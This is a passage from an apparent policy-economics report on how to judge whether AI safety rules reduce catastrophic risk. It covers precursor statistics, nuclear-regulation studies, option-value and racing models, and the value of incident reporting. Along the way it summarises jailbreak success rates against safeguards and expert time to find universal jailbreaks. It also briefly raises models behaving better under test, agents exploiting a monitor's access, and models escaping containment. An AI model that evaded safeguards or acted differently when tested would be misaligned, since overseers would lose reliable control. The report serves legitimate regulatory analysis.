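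The last step is the hardest to check. A rule might halve the number of precursors by preventing mostly minor ones, which would lower the probability of disaster by much less than half. Drug regulators have a similar problem. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) explain in *An FDA for AI?* that in some fields of medicine, regulators now approve most or all new drugs based on surrogate endpoints, measurements such as tumor growth that stand in for illness and death. Medical researchers can eventually compare a surrogate with actual deaths, but researchers who study AI catastrophes have no such outcome to compare with their precursors.

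### Comparing precursor counts

Difference-in-differences cannot detect a change in catastrophes, but it is useful when the outcome is a precursor event, because precursors are more common and an analyst can usually trace each one to a particular company.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that over ten years an unregulated group of developers has 40 precursors and an otherwise comparable regulated group has 20. If the rule made no difference, each of the 60 precursors would be equally likely to come from either group. A split at least this uneven would then occur about 1.3 percent of the time, so the difference is significant at the usual 5 percent level.

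After five years, the same groups might have had 20 and 10 precursors. The ratio is the same, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 10 percent of the time, so the difference is not statistically significant. If the rule does halve the rate, a five-year study has about a 40 percent chance of detecting the effect, and a ten-year study has about a 70 percent chance. A government that ended the rule because a five-year study found no significant difference could easily be ending one that works.

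Even the ten-year result is imprecise. It is consistent with a reduction of anywhere from roughly 15 to 70 percent. The calculation also took for granted that the groups were comparable. If the analyst has to establish this from earlier records, chance affects those records too. Suppose each group had 40 precursors in the ten years before the rule. The estimated effect, on a logarithmic scale, and its standard error (a measure of how much chance could move it) are then:

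effect = ln(20/40) − ln(40/40) = −0.69

standard error = √(1/20 + 1/40 + 1/40 + 1/40) = 0.35

The effect is 1.96 times its standard error, which is almost exactly the borderline for significance at the 5 percent level.

These counts are realistic for a large industry. Hunter counted 74 precursors at US nuclear plants from 2015 to 2024, or 37 for each half of the industry. A decade of data on every American reactor would therefore be barely enough to detect the effect of a rule that halved precursors. The groups must also detect and report events equally well, which they may not do if the rule requires better monitoring.

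### Nuclear plants under new owners

In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), the economist Catherine Hausman applied this method to American nuclear reactors. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, utilities that charged regulated prices sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent companies, which sold electricity at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money. Hausman compared the change in safety at the sold reactors with the change at those the utilities kept.

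Hausman's outcomes included fires, serious enforcement actions, workers' radiation exposure and "initiating events", unplanned changes in power that indicate a malfunction. In a London School of Economics blog summary, Hausman (2014) reports that all four fell at the sold reactors relative to the others, although the estimates are noisy because such events are infrequent. Other researchers had found that the sales raised electricity generation by 10 percentage points, or more than 40 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so safety seemed to improve even though the reactors were running more.

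Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, found a much smaller and less significant effect after correcting what they considered errors in the methods and data of research on initiating events. The effect was no longer significant when they left out 2008 and 2009, or used only data from before 2008. Hausman responded in a *Comment* (2019) in the same journal. A result that depends on two years of data is weak evidence that the sales made reactors safer. It also gives little support to the fear that the sales made reactors more dangerous, though it can't rule that out.

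The sales changed the owners' incentives but were not a safety rule, since the same regulator supervised both groups before and after. Hausman suggests that the new owners improved their maintenance because an owner who sells at market prices loses a lot of profit in an unplanned shutdown. The incentive to prevent a catastrophe is much weaker, because the law limits what the owner would have to pay, so she concludes that strict safety regulation is still necessary. She acknowledges that nobody can measure the risk of catastrophe directly and presumes that it rises and falls with the outcomes she counted. That presumption could fail if an owner avoided shutdowns by keeping a reactor running when it might be unsafe, which would lower the count while raising the risk.

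*Uranium Triangle* (2022) examines a safety requirement more directly: the review a reactor had to pass to get an operating license. Reactors with longer reviews later had lower rates of reportable safety events, even after many statistical adjustments. This fits the idea that scrutiny works, but the regulator did not set review lengths at random. Reactors with long reviews may have differed in ways the adjustments missed, so this evidence is weaker than what a good before-and-after comparison with a control group would provide.

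### What AI safeguard tests show

There are too few frontier developers for a comparison like Hausman's, but researchers can get evidence about the third step, the change in hazard, by testing the same model with and without a safeguard. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, a position paper from the research organization FAR.AI, found that leading companies rarely do both tests, that their methods differ, and that their published results are often too vague to guide policy. Either test alone can mislead, because a test without safeguards exaggerates the danger from a well-protected product, and a test with them does not show what someone who stole the model could do.

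Anthropic tested a Claude model with and without filters on its inputs and outputs, and published both results in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Its researchers used 10,000 machine-written prompts to try to make the model give forbidden help, mainly with weapons. The attempts succeeded 86 percent of the time without the filters and 4.4 percent of the time with them.

That is a 95 percent fall in successful attempts, but the fall in risk could be much smaller because attackers can try again. If each attempt independently had a 4.4 percent chance of success, someone who made 16 attempts would probably succeed at least once. In a public challenge that followed, four people got past the filters at all eight levels. The benefit could also be small if Rinehart is right that lack of access to materials stops people from building weapons, because blocking the information would then prevent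 few attacks.

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes AISI's independent tests for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that defeat a model's safeguards across many different requests. To find one for biological misuse, AISI's experts needed about 10 minutes with one model and more than seven hours with another released six months later. They still found ways around the safeguards of every system they tested. Safeguards that take an expert seven hours to defeat probably stop most casual users, but a determined group can spend much longer trying.

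A good result in a safeguard test is not an estimate of r, as the incidents of 2026 show. OpenAI had switched off its production filters for the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face, so the filters removed none of the risk in that case.

There is less evidence on compliance. Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on eight promises they had made to the US government. The average score was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. These scores measure compliance that outsiders can verify, because they depend on what companies disclosed, and a company may have good security that it prefers not to describe. The study does not show how likely theft of model weights is, or how much a legal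 duty would improve on a voluntary promise.

### Approval before release

A stricter type of rule would require developers to get a regulator's permission before releasing a model, or perhaps even before training it. Carpenter and Ezell call this approval regulation, and define it as mandatory testing combined with the regulator's power to refuse permission based on the results. The best-known example is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new drugs. SB 53, by contrast, requires developers to disclose information but not to get permission.

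Requiring approval gives companies a strong reason to test carefully, because they can't sell the product otherwise. Carpenter and Ezell argue that approval works for drugs under conditions that frontier AI mostly does not yet meet. A drug is a specific molecule that stays the same after approval, but developers and customers can change an AI model's behavior through further training or new software. It is unclear when the changed model counts as a new one that needs its own approval.

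The tests are also less informative than drug trials. AI testers often rely on red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave, and they tend to look for failures someone has already imagined. Financial stress tests had this weakness before the 2008 crisis, when they did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model might also behave better during a test than in use.

Even the FDA struggles to enforce some of its requirements. Five years after it approved a group of new drugs in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of the 85 commitments they had made to study the drugs further. AI regulators would also have to find developers who did not ask for permission. The largest training runs need so much computing power that data center operators could detect them, but detection becomes harder if better methods let developers train powerful models with less computing power.

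Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of an approval system for AI. Drug regulation developed over most of a century, and they think regulators could learn what an approval system would need from lighter rules on reporting and testing. They also recognize that, under this gradual approach, the most severe harm could come before regulators have learned enough to prevent it.

### When compliance adds little safety

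A developer can comply with a rule without becoming safer. It may produce all the required documents, or train a model to pass a particular test without fixing the underlying problem. Similarly, Trout notes that critics of regulation by insurers have documented insurers encouraging customers to avoid liability by ticking boxes or hiding information. An audit that only checks whether a document exists is therefore evidence of compliance, the second step in the chain, but not of greater safety, the third.

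A safeguard can also create new dangers. Nichols and Wildavsky argue in *Nuclear Power Regulation* that each new safety device in a nuclear plant interacts with the rest of the plant, sometimes in ways that threaten safe operation. An AI monitor could create a similar danger if it needed broad access to a developer's systems and an agent learned to exploit that access.

False confidence can cancel a real improvement in safety. In another invented case, a mandatory test leads to fixes that make each use of a model 20 percent less likely to cause a disaster. The test also reassures the developer so much that it allows 25 percent more use, so the total risk stays the same (0.8 × 1.25 = 1). An analyst who looked only at the risk per use would report an r of 20 percent. To avoid this mistake, evaluators should measure how much developers use their models, and with what permissions, before and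 after the rule.

### Risk that moves to rivals

A rule can also make the developers it covers safer while increasing the risk from others. In the earlier calculation, covered developers account for 80 percent of the risk. If p is 0.5 percent, they account for 0.4 percentage points and uncovered developers for the other 0.1. The rule removes 16 percent of the total, or 0.08 points. If customers and researchers then move to uncovered developers, and this raises the risk from them by 30 percent, or 0.03 points, the net reduction is 0.05 points. In that case r is 10 percent and the rule only just breaks even. If the risk from uncovered developers rose by 80 percent, the rule would not reduce the total risk at all.

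Carpenter and Ezell warn that countries with laxer rules could attract laboratories and data centers, and they think international coordination matters more for AI than for drugs. But countries don't always compete by weakening their rules. For example, European drug regulation was once less strict than American regulation but later moved closer to it.

Competition also affects how much risk developers take. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms compete to be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. When more firms compete, each devotes a larger share to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

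If there are enough firms, they keep racing even though building AGI has a negative expected value for them. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, this is because a catastrophe caused by a rival would harm a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win.

In the model, when there are few firms, a rule that limits computing power could delay AGI but make it more dangerous when it arrived. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but a small number of firms would also put enough of the extra resources into safety to make AGI safer. Above a critical number of firms, extra resources make AGI more dangerous, so a limit reduces the danger. Merging firms could also lower the risk in the model, although it might raise the rule's cost, C, by weakening ordinary competition.

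*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) compares rules in another model. Three developers race from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The race takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Requiring all three to use a quarter of their computing power for safety lowers that chance to 53.6 percent, an r of about 29 percent. Setting the same limit on the share each can use for research lengthens the race to 69 months and lowers the chance to 4.1 percent, an r of about 95 percent. If only one developer slows down, its rivals slow only partly, and the risk falls much less than under a rule that applies to all three.

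Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. It commits them to safety controls and audits but does not limit how fast they develop AI. In the model, the audits can reduce risk by improving safety, but they don't slow the race. None of these figures is an estimate of the real risk. The 75 percent figure comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the results also depend on assumptions about how much safety improves when development slows.

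Rivals can sometimes restrain each other without a common rule. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that observe each other's progress and can change speed at any time. The firms race if the hazard is low, but if it is high, racing is no longer stable and the leading firm pauses when it gets too far ahead of safety research. At intermediate hazard levels, either outcome is possible. A rule might therefore lower the risk very little if the firms would have slowed down anyway, or a great deal if it moved them from racing to restraint.

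Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until release, because one firm can build a larger lead before the other responds. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a rule that made internal capabilities visible earlier could therefore reduce risk without limiting the speed of development. A report published only at release would come too late to have this effect.

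## Weighing irreversible harm against what can be learned over time

A government can hold a technology back temporarily and reconsider later. Waiting is worthwhile only if the government learns something useful in the meantime and if deployment would be hard to undo. Option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known, is one of the main arguments for slowing AI before anyone has shown that the danger is real, although the same reasoning sometimes favors going ahead.

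### Where option value comes from

Two papers introduced the idea to economics in 1974 by showing that people who ignore what they might learn later make irreversible choices too readily. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop wild land that nobody could restore. Claude Henry reached a similar result in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*.

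An invented example with two periods shows why. A technology yields 10 in each period if it is safe. There is a 10 percent chance that it is dangerous, in which case it still yields 10 in the first period but, once deployed, causes a loss of 150 in the second.

| Choice | Result if safe (90%) | Result if dangerous (10%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 10 + 10 = 20 | 10 − 150 = −140 | 4 |
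| Wait, learn the truth, deploy only if safe | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Wait, learn nothing, deploy anyway | 10 | −150 | −6 |
| Never deploy | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Deploying now is worth 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × (10 − 150) = 4. Waiting a period and learning the truth is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. If the government would learn nothing by waiting, it should deploy now, because deploying in the second period would have a negative expected value. A government that waited would therefore never deploy, and waiting would be worth 0.

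The option value is the difference between waiting with learning and waiting without it, which is 9. An analyst who ignores learning compares 4 for deploying with 0 for waiting and recommends deployment. If the analyst subtracts the lost option value from the value of deploying, the result is 4 − 9 = −5, and the recommendation reverses. The reversal does not require risk aversion, because the government in the example cares only about expected value.

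If this government would learn nothing by waiting, it should deploy when the probability of danger is below 12.5 percent. If waiting will reveal whether the danger is real, it should deploy immediately only when that probability is below 6.7 percent. Between those two figures, it should wait only because it will learn the answer.

Real tests miss some dangerous technologies. Suppose the government waits for test results and deploys whenever it finds nothing wrong. Waiting is then better than deploying now only if the test catches at least two-thirds of dangerous technologies. A delay spent on weak tests can therefore be worse than no delay.

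### Irreversible losses on both sides

Holding a technology back can also be hard to undo. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck made option value a standard part of business economics in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). A company that builds a factory cannot get all its money back if demand collapses, so it should often wait until it expects more than a bare profit. The same logic applies when a government imposes a rule, because researchers may move abroad, investors may abandon projects for good, and companies that profit from the rule may lobby to keep it after its original reason has gone.

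In the invented example, waiting is still better than deploying now if the chance that a one-period ban becomes permanent, even though the technology proves safe, is below 56 percent. If the delay instead lets a foreign rival take most of the market, so that a safe technology yields only 4 in the second period rather than 10, waiting is worth 3.6, slightly less than deploying now. An expiry date makes a rule easier to undo, but the rule may then expire before anyone has learned enough to decide.

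Even the prospect of a rule can discourage investment. Galasso and Luo, whose work Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, cites, found that patenting on medical implants fell by 35 percent after a potential extension of product liability law. (Gans is a different economist from Gan, whose model of three racing developers appeared earlier.)

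The prospect of better information does not always favor caution either. *Scientific Progress and Irreversibility* (2000), by Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich, shows this for harm that builds up over time, such as pollution. If people will soon know how serious a problem is, they can respond to it more precisely, which makes some exposure today easier to accept. Leaving irreversibility aside, and under one standard description of people's preferences, the prospect of learning calls for more restraint today only if people are not very averse to risk.

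Changing the invented example gives a simpler case in which learning favors speed. Suppose the government will learn the truth after one period whether or not it deploys, and can withdraw the technology before the loss occurs. Deploying now is worth 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 10 = 19 and waiting is worth 9, so deploying has an advantage of 10, compared with 4 without learning. If withdrawal might fail, deploying is still better as long as withdrawal has at least a one-in-three chance of success.

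The case for waiting depends on how people learn about the danger and whether they can act on what they learn. Economists who have modeled AI regulation make different assumptions about both, which explains most of their disagreement.

### Learning as time passes

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that society learns by waiting. Each sector of an economy can switch from an old technology to a new one, such as AI, whose productivity grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, an event they call a disaster. If a disaster occurs, some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back.

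In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the disaster, if one is coming, arrives at a random time that does not depend on how many sectors use the technology. Each year without a disaster is therefore slight evidence that none will come. They start with a 20 percent probability of disaster and assume that a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average. By Bayes' rule, the probability falls to about 8 percent after 20 years without a disaster and 3 percent after 40.

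The best policy in this model is to adopt the technology gradually, starting with the sectors where it would do the least damage. In a numerical example, half of the affected sectors cannot switch back, and the damage in each sector is one to five times its output. The old technology grows by 2 percent a year. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8 percent.

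In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a better technology should spread more slowly because they assume that damage grows along with the technology's productivity, since a more capable system can do more harm when someone misuses it. They discount the future at 4 percent a year. At that rate, harm that nobody can stop has a present value of about 71 times its first-year amount if it grows by 2.6 percent a year, and 500 times if it grows by 3.8 percent. The benefits grow in the same way, but society loses only a small part of them by starting later. If the damage is smaller than the technology's output, the result reverses, and faster growth speeds up adoption.

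These timescales are a poor guide to policy. The new technology starts no more productive than the old one, so early adopters gain almost nothing. Under the model's formula, no sector should adopt it for about the first 18 years in the slower case and nine in the faster one. Acemoglu and Lensman do not present the example as a forecast, and they call the uncertainty about its inputs huge.

The result about private companies is more robust. A company that bears only part of the damage from a disaster will adopt the technology too early. It may also use the technology in the wrong sectors, because the uses that harm society most are not always the ones that harm the company. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a separate tax for each sector could correct this, but a regulator would need to know a lot about each sector to set the right rate. A temporary ban on the most dangerous uses needs less information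 and still improves on no regulation.

### Learning from use

Gans keeps a similar two-period setup but changes the source of learning. In his main model, people can discover harm only by using the technology, and more use makes discovery more likely. He calls the alternative "lab learning", where researchers can discover harm without any public use.

If a government can reverse adoption, the chance to learn from use is a reason to adopt sooner. Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 10 in each period but has a 40 percent chance of also causing harm of 30 (again invented numbers). Adopting it for one period has an expected value of −2. But full use shows whether the technology is safe, so the government can continue only if it is, which adds 0.6 × 10 = 6. The total is 4, so the government should adopt the technology despite the expected loss in the first period. It would have no such reason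 to accept that loss if the learning came from lab research instead.

The results are more mixed when adoption is irreversible. A planner who expects the benefits to exceed the harm should slow down under either kind of learning. A moderately pessimistic planner, who would otherwise reject the technology, should allow some use if that is the only way to learn.

Gans assumes that the chance of noticing harm equals the share of full adoption, so a trial with a tenth of the population has a one-in-ten chance of revealing it. Under this assumption, if the invented technology cannot be withdrawn, a trial with a tenth of users is worth only 0.4, compared with 4 for deploying it now. The best policy is to deploy to about 83 percent of users, which is worth 4.4, so the prospect of learning barely changes the decision.

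Gans was mainly thinking of harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, which a government can observe and respond to. His argument for speed is much weaker for catastrophes, because a government cannot rely on trial and error if an error might kill a large share of the population. It would have to learn from precursor events while AI is in use, and act on them before one escalated.

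He also notes that lab learning works well only if the technology behaves in the world as it did in the lab, which is less likely when the outcome depends on how millions of people respond. His example is a social media algorithm that seems harmless in the short run but changes people's behavior once it is widely used.

### Limited tests before release

A small trial is much more attractive if it reveals more than its size would suggest. Suppose that deploying the invented technology to a tenth of users is enough to learn for certain whether it is safe. The trial yields 1 in the first period. In the second, the government gets 10 from full deployment if the technology is safe and loses 15 if it is dangerous. The expected value is 0.9 × 11 + 0.1 × (1 − 15) = 8.5, almost as good as the 9 from learning without any deployment.

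*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models this possibility. In the model, the first users of a new system provide the most information, and beyond some number of users, further testing reveals nothing more. The best test size balances the value of the information against the expected harm to the people exposed. Under one plausible assumption about how quickly information accumulates, halving the ratio of benefit to harm reduces the best test size to a quarter.

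Developers in the model are more optimistic than the rest of society and bear only part of the harm, so they run tests that are too large and release systems they should withdraw. Guerreiro and colleagues find that taxing the harm, economists' usual remedy, generally fails when regulators can't observe what developers believe. A tax on actual damage does little to deter a developer who expects none, and it fails if the damage exceeds what the developer could pay, which is a serious limitation for catastrophes. A tax on expected damage could work if the regulator adjusted it to each developer's beliefs, but developers would then have a reason to lie about those beliefs.

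They therefore propose regulation in two stages. The regulator first decides whether to allow immediate release or require a test on a limited number of users. If it requires a test, it then uses the results to approve the system or order its withdrawal. In the model, this achieves the best possible outcome even if the regulator doesn't know what developers think.

Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing as a real example of a limited release. Through this project, Anthropic gave restricted access to its Claude Mythos model in April 2026. The example shows that a developer may choose to limit a release, but it doesn't test the main claim of the paper's model, which is about how developers' choices compare with what would be best for society.

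The two-stage policy depends on the regulator being able to reverse the first stage. If it can't, Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that the policy becomes a single decision to allow or forbid release. They reach this result by giving the second period no weight, which is an extreme way to represent irreversibility. In the invented trial above, the harm to the first tenth of users was irreversible, yet the trial was still valuable because the government could protect the other nine-tenths. The same would apply to an AI system if the test was contained. But a dangerous model that escaped from a test with a hundred users could do as much damage as one that escaped after a general release.

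### Limits on speed

A regulator may not know whether a company learns about a technology by scaling it up or as time passes. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a company that learns in both ways and cannot scale the technology back down. The regulator in the model does not know how the company learns or exactly what it wants, but does know that the company and society agree on whether an outcome is good or bad, although the company gains more from good outcomes or loses less from bad ones.

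Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the policy with the best result in the worst case, where the company's way of learning and its motives are as unfavorable to society as possible. That policy is an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the company may scale the technology in each period. The regulator raises the cap as it receives reassuring information.

The regulator sets the cap at the speed it would choose itself, given what it knows. If the company goes more slowly, it probably has private information that makes caution worthwhile. Society has at least as much to lose as the company, so it benefits from that caution too. If the company wants to go faster, the cap prevents it. A tax, by contrast, could distort the company's decision to slow down.

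In the model, only an adaptive speed limit both has this worst-case guarantee and never gives the regulator a reason to abandon it partway through. This matters because companies have little reason to respect a limit they expect a government to drop as soon as it becomes expensive.

However, the guarantee depends on how good the regulator's own information is. A regulator that learns nothing about AI might set the cap too high, or set it far too low and give up large benefits. A policy with the best worst-case outcome can also do poorly on average. The cap holds back even a company that has discovered its technology is safe but can't prove it.

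Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, explain what can go wrong without a firm limit. Suppose a company continues its research as long as no disaster has happened. Each month without a disaster makes it slightly more optimistic, just enough to continue, even though a regulator with the same beliefs would stop. Under policies such as a constant tax on research, society's potential losses are unlimited. Rare, extreme disasters naturally produce this pattern because the record stays clean until one happens. NASA's managers reasoned in a similar way about the damaged seals on the space shuttle.

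The four approaches differ in their assumptions at least as much as in their conclusions.

| Model | How people learn about the danger | Can they undo adoption? | Best policy in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | As time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology | In some sectors | Adopt gradually, with the most dangerous uses last |
| Gans | Mainly from use | He considers both cases | Adopt faster if reversible, and otherwise slow down if optimistic |
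| Guerreiro and colleagues | From a limited release | Yes, in the main model | Test on a limited number of users, then approve or withdraw |
| Koh and Sanguanmoo | From use and as time passes | No | Cap the speed, and adjust the cap as the regulator learns |

None of these models contains a measurement of how quickly people learn about AI's dangers. An advocate of delay who cites Acemoglu and Lensman and an advocate of speed who cites Gans disagree about whether researchers can discover the important dangers before release, though they could agree on all the mathematics.

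### A ceiling on risk and a deadline

Besides finding out whether a technology is dangerous, researchers can use the time to make it safer. Koh and Sanguanmoo include this as an extension of their model, and it is the main subject of Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026).

Gan examines two promises that a regulator might make together. The first is to keep the monthly probability of catastrophe, defined here as an irreversible loss of human control over AI, below a ceiling. The second is to delay no stage of AI development by more than a year compared with development at full speed. The one-year limit represents the lead over a foreign rival. Whether the regulator can keep both promises depends on how much a month of safety research reduces the risk, which nobody has measured.

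The numbers come from the same scenario as Gan's racing model, in which the critical period of development lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Most of the danger comes in the last three months, when AI is most capable. Without any safety research, the risk from just operating the final model would be 57 times the ceiling, so researchers would have to halve it almost six times to reach the ceiling.

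If all of the developer's computing power went to safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months at the productivity that Gan fitted to the scenario. The whole reduction would take at least 17.2 months, and the regulator has 30 (the original 18 plus the 12 that the deadline allows). Keeping both promises is impossible if safety research is less than 57 percent (17.2/30) as productive as assumed.

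That minimum leaves no computing power for developing AI. Gan's practical policy has two steps:

1. For 12 months, the developer stops advancing its models and uses all of its computing power for safety research.
2. It then follows its original development path, a year late. Computing power has quadrupled by then, so this takes an eighth of the total instead of a half, and the rest goes to safety research.

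This policy fulfills both promises if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. The table compares it with proceeding at full speed and with a cheaper version that pauses for 7.5 months and then leaves some computing power for customers.

| Policy | Productivity of safety research | Chance of catastrophe | Five-year service value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | As assumed | 75% | None |
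| 12-month pause, all spare computing power to safety | 69% of the assumed level | 8% | 13% |
| 12-month pause, all spare computing power to safety | As assumed | 2% | 13% |
| Cheapest version, with a 7.5-month pause | As assumed | 8% | 4.1% |

Gan's headline comparison is 8 percent against 75 percent, in exchange for losing 13 percent of the value that customers would have received over five years. But the two percentages are based on different productivities. At the same productivity, the comparison is 2 percent against 75. The loss is also a much larger share of the value over a shorter period. Customers get nothing for the first 30 months, so they lose the entire value of the first two years. It is hard to imagine a company surviving that without government support, or a government imposing it without very strong evidence.

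All of these figures follow from assumed inputs, which Gan says are not estimates. Gan derives the productivity of safety research, for instance, from the AI Futures Project's judgment that a system of government limits on risk would lower the chance of catastrophe to about 40 percent. Gan also assumes that this system is equivalent to a 12-month pause.

The policy also depends on early safety research remaining useful for much more capable models. If half of that knowledge becomes obsolete as AI advances, the two-step policy requires safety research to be more productive than the scenario assumes. If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down can increase the chance of catastrophe, because society lives with dangerous models for longer. In one of Gan's comparisons, a rule that reserves fixed shares of computing power for customers and safety raises that chance by 5.4 percentage points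 in this case.

The timing of a pause matters for the same reason. In the scenario, an extra month of safety research reduces the total risk if it comes early, when the current model is fairly harmless and most of the danger lies ahead. After about month 17 of the 18, pausing adds risk, because the developer is already operating a dangerous model and there is little future danger left to prevent. If later models make safety research much more productive and early knowledge fades, the best time to begin a year's pause moves from the start to about month nine. But a regulator that waits that long must be sure the risk has not already passed the ceiling.

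### What an evaluator has to find out

The invented example leads to a simple test for whether waiting is worthwhile. Let t be the chance that tests during the wait would reveal a danger that exists, and u the chance that use would reveal it in time if the government deployed now. Let w be the chance that people could then withdraw the technology before the disaster. Waiting is better if:

(t − u × w) × p × L > C

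Here p is the probability that the technology is dangerous, and C is the benefit lost during the wait. The condition is the earlier break-even condition with t − u × w in place of r. In the original example, tests reveal everything (t = 1) and withdrawal is impossible (w = 0), so the left side is 0.1 × 150 = 15, which exceeds the 10 lost by waiting. For the $10 trillion catastrophe, if a new model has a 1 percent chance of causing it and the delay costs $50 billion, waiting is worthwhile only if t − u × w is above 0.5.

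An evaluator first has to find out who learns. A developer may discover a problem long before outsiders hear of it, as OpenAI's staff did with the agents' message board. If only the company learns, a government gains little by waiting unless it can get the information, and paying for that directly has its own advantages and drawbacks.

The source of the information determines t and u. Tests before release can show whether a model helps people make weapons, for example, but they may miss dangers that depend on how many copies are running or how people use them. An evaluator can check how many of the dangers discovered in earlier models the developers' tests had caught before release. A regulator that requires a delay should be able to name the tests researchers will run during it and the results that would change its decision.

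Speed matters because information that arrives after an irreversible step has no option value. At the rate of learning that Acemoglu and Lensman assume, 18 months without a disaster would lower a 20 percent probability of danger only to about 19 percent. If AI develops as quickly as in Gan's scenario, a government that only waited would learn almost nothing before the critical period ended. It would need much faster sources of evidence, such as tests and precursor events.

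Finally, the evaluator must establish whether anyone could still stop the model from being used. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off, but nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded its weights. For such a release, w is close to zero and the case for testing first is much stronger. Stopping a model also takes legal authority and trained staff. Winter and Bullock warn in *Radical Optionality* that governments will probably be too late to respond proportionately if they start building this capacity only when the risks are unmistakable.

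The ability to stop also does little good if nobody uses it, as when OpenAI's staff let a test continue after the June alert. An evaluator should therefore estimate w from drills and real shutdowns, including how long they took and who had to approve them.

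## Valuing the information that a reporting rule produces

A government can also learn about AI's dangers without holding the technology back, by requiring developers to report what they find. Such a rule may prevent little harm by itself, and its main benefit is that the government can make better decisions later. Economists measure that benefit as the value of information, the expected gain from deciding with a piece of information instead of without it.

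### How to calculate the value

Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer showed in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) how to work out whether a sample is worth its cost before collecting it. Ronald Howard argued in *Information Value Theory* (1966) that the value of information depends on what is at stake in a decision as well as on how uncertain people are. Information that removes much uncertainty is still worth nothing if the decision would be the same without it.

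In an invented example, separate from the $5 billion rule, a government is considering a stricter rule that costs $8 billion a year. There is a 10 percent chance that the hazard from frontier models is high, in which case the rule is worth $50 billion a year. Otherwise it is worth nothing. Without more information, the rule is worth an average of $5 billion a year, less than its cost, so the government does not adopt it.

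If the government could learn for certain whether the hazard is high, it would adopt the rule only when the hazard is high. Perfect information is therefore worth 0.1 × (50 − 8) = $4.2 billion a year, which is the most that any information about the hazard can be worth.

Real reports miss some dangers and exaggerate others. Suppose that developers' reports raise an alarm in 70 percent of cases where the hazard is high and in 10 percent of cases where it is not.

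| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard is high | 7% | 3% | 10% |
| Hazard is not high | 9% | 81% | 90% |
| Total | 16% | 84% | 100% |

After an alarm, the probability of a high hazard is 7/16, or 44 percent. The rule is then worth about $22 billion on average, so the government adopts it. Without an alarm, the probability falls to 3.6 percent and the rule is worth $1.8 billion, so the government does not adopt it. The value of the reports is 0.07 × 50 − 0.16 × 8 = $2.2 billion a year.

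This value depends heavily on what the government believed beforehand. The stricter rule is worth its cost when the probability of a high hazard is above 16 percent (8/50), so reports matter only if they can move the government's estimate across that threshold.

| Probability of a high hazard before any report | Decision without reports | Value of perfect information | Value of the reports |
|---|---|---|---|
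| 2% | No rule | $0.8 billion | Nothing |
| 10% | No rule | $4.2 billion | $2.2 billion |
| 20% | Adopt the rule | $6.4 billion | $3.2 billion |
| 50% | Adopt the rule | $4.0 billion | Nothing |

If the probability starts at 2 percent, an alarm raises it only to 12.5 percent, so the government still refuses the rule. At 50 percent, it adopts the rule even without an alarm. At 20 percent, the reports are valuable because they let the government drop an expensive rule when no alarm comes. People who oppose the stricter rule can therefore have good reasons to want the reports.

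The reports are also worth nothing if no one would act on them. If there is only a 50 percent chance that the government would adopt the rule after an alarm, their value falls from $2.2 billion to $1.1 billion. Reporting can cost far less than that. Rinehart's count of the paperwork under a draft of New York's RAISE Act implied a cost of about $2.3 million for eight developers. With the invented benefits above, the reports would be worth that much if the chance of the government acting were slightly more than 1 in 1,000, though the count may omit some costs.

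The calculation leaves out the possible benefit of developers being more careful because they know they will have to report. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, include this among the goals of reporting, along with making people aware of risks and helping policymakers respond to them. An evaluator would count the effect of this added care as part of r, the fraction of the risk that the rule removes.

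### What developers must report

California's SB 53 has required frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services (OES) since January 2026. LawAI's *Recommended Amendments to California's AI Incident Reporting Provisions*, from a legal research institute, divides these into four categories:

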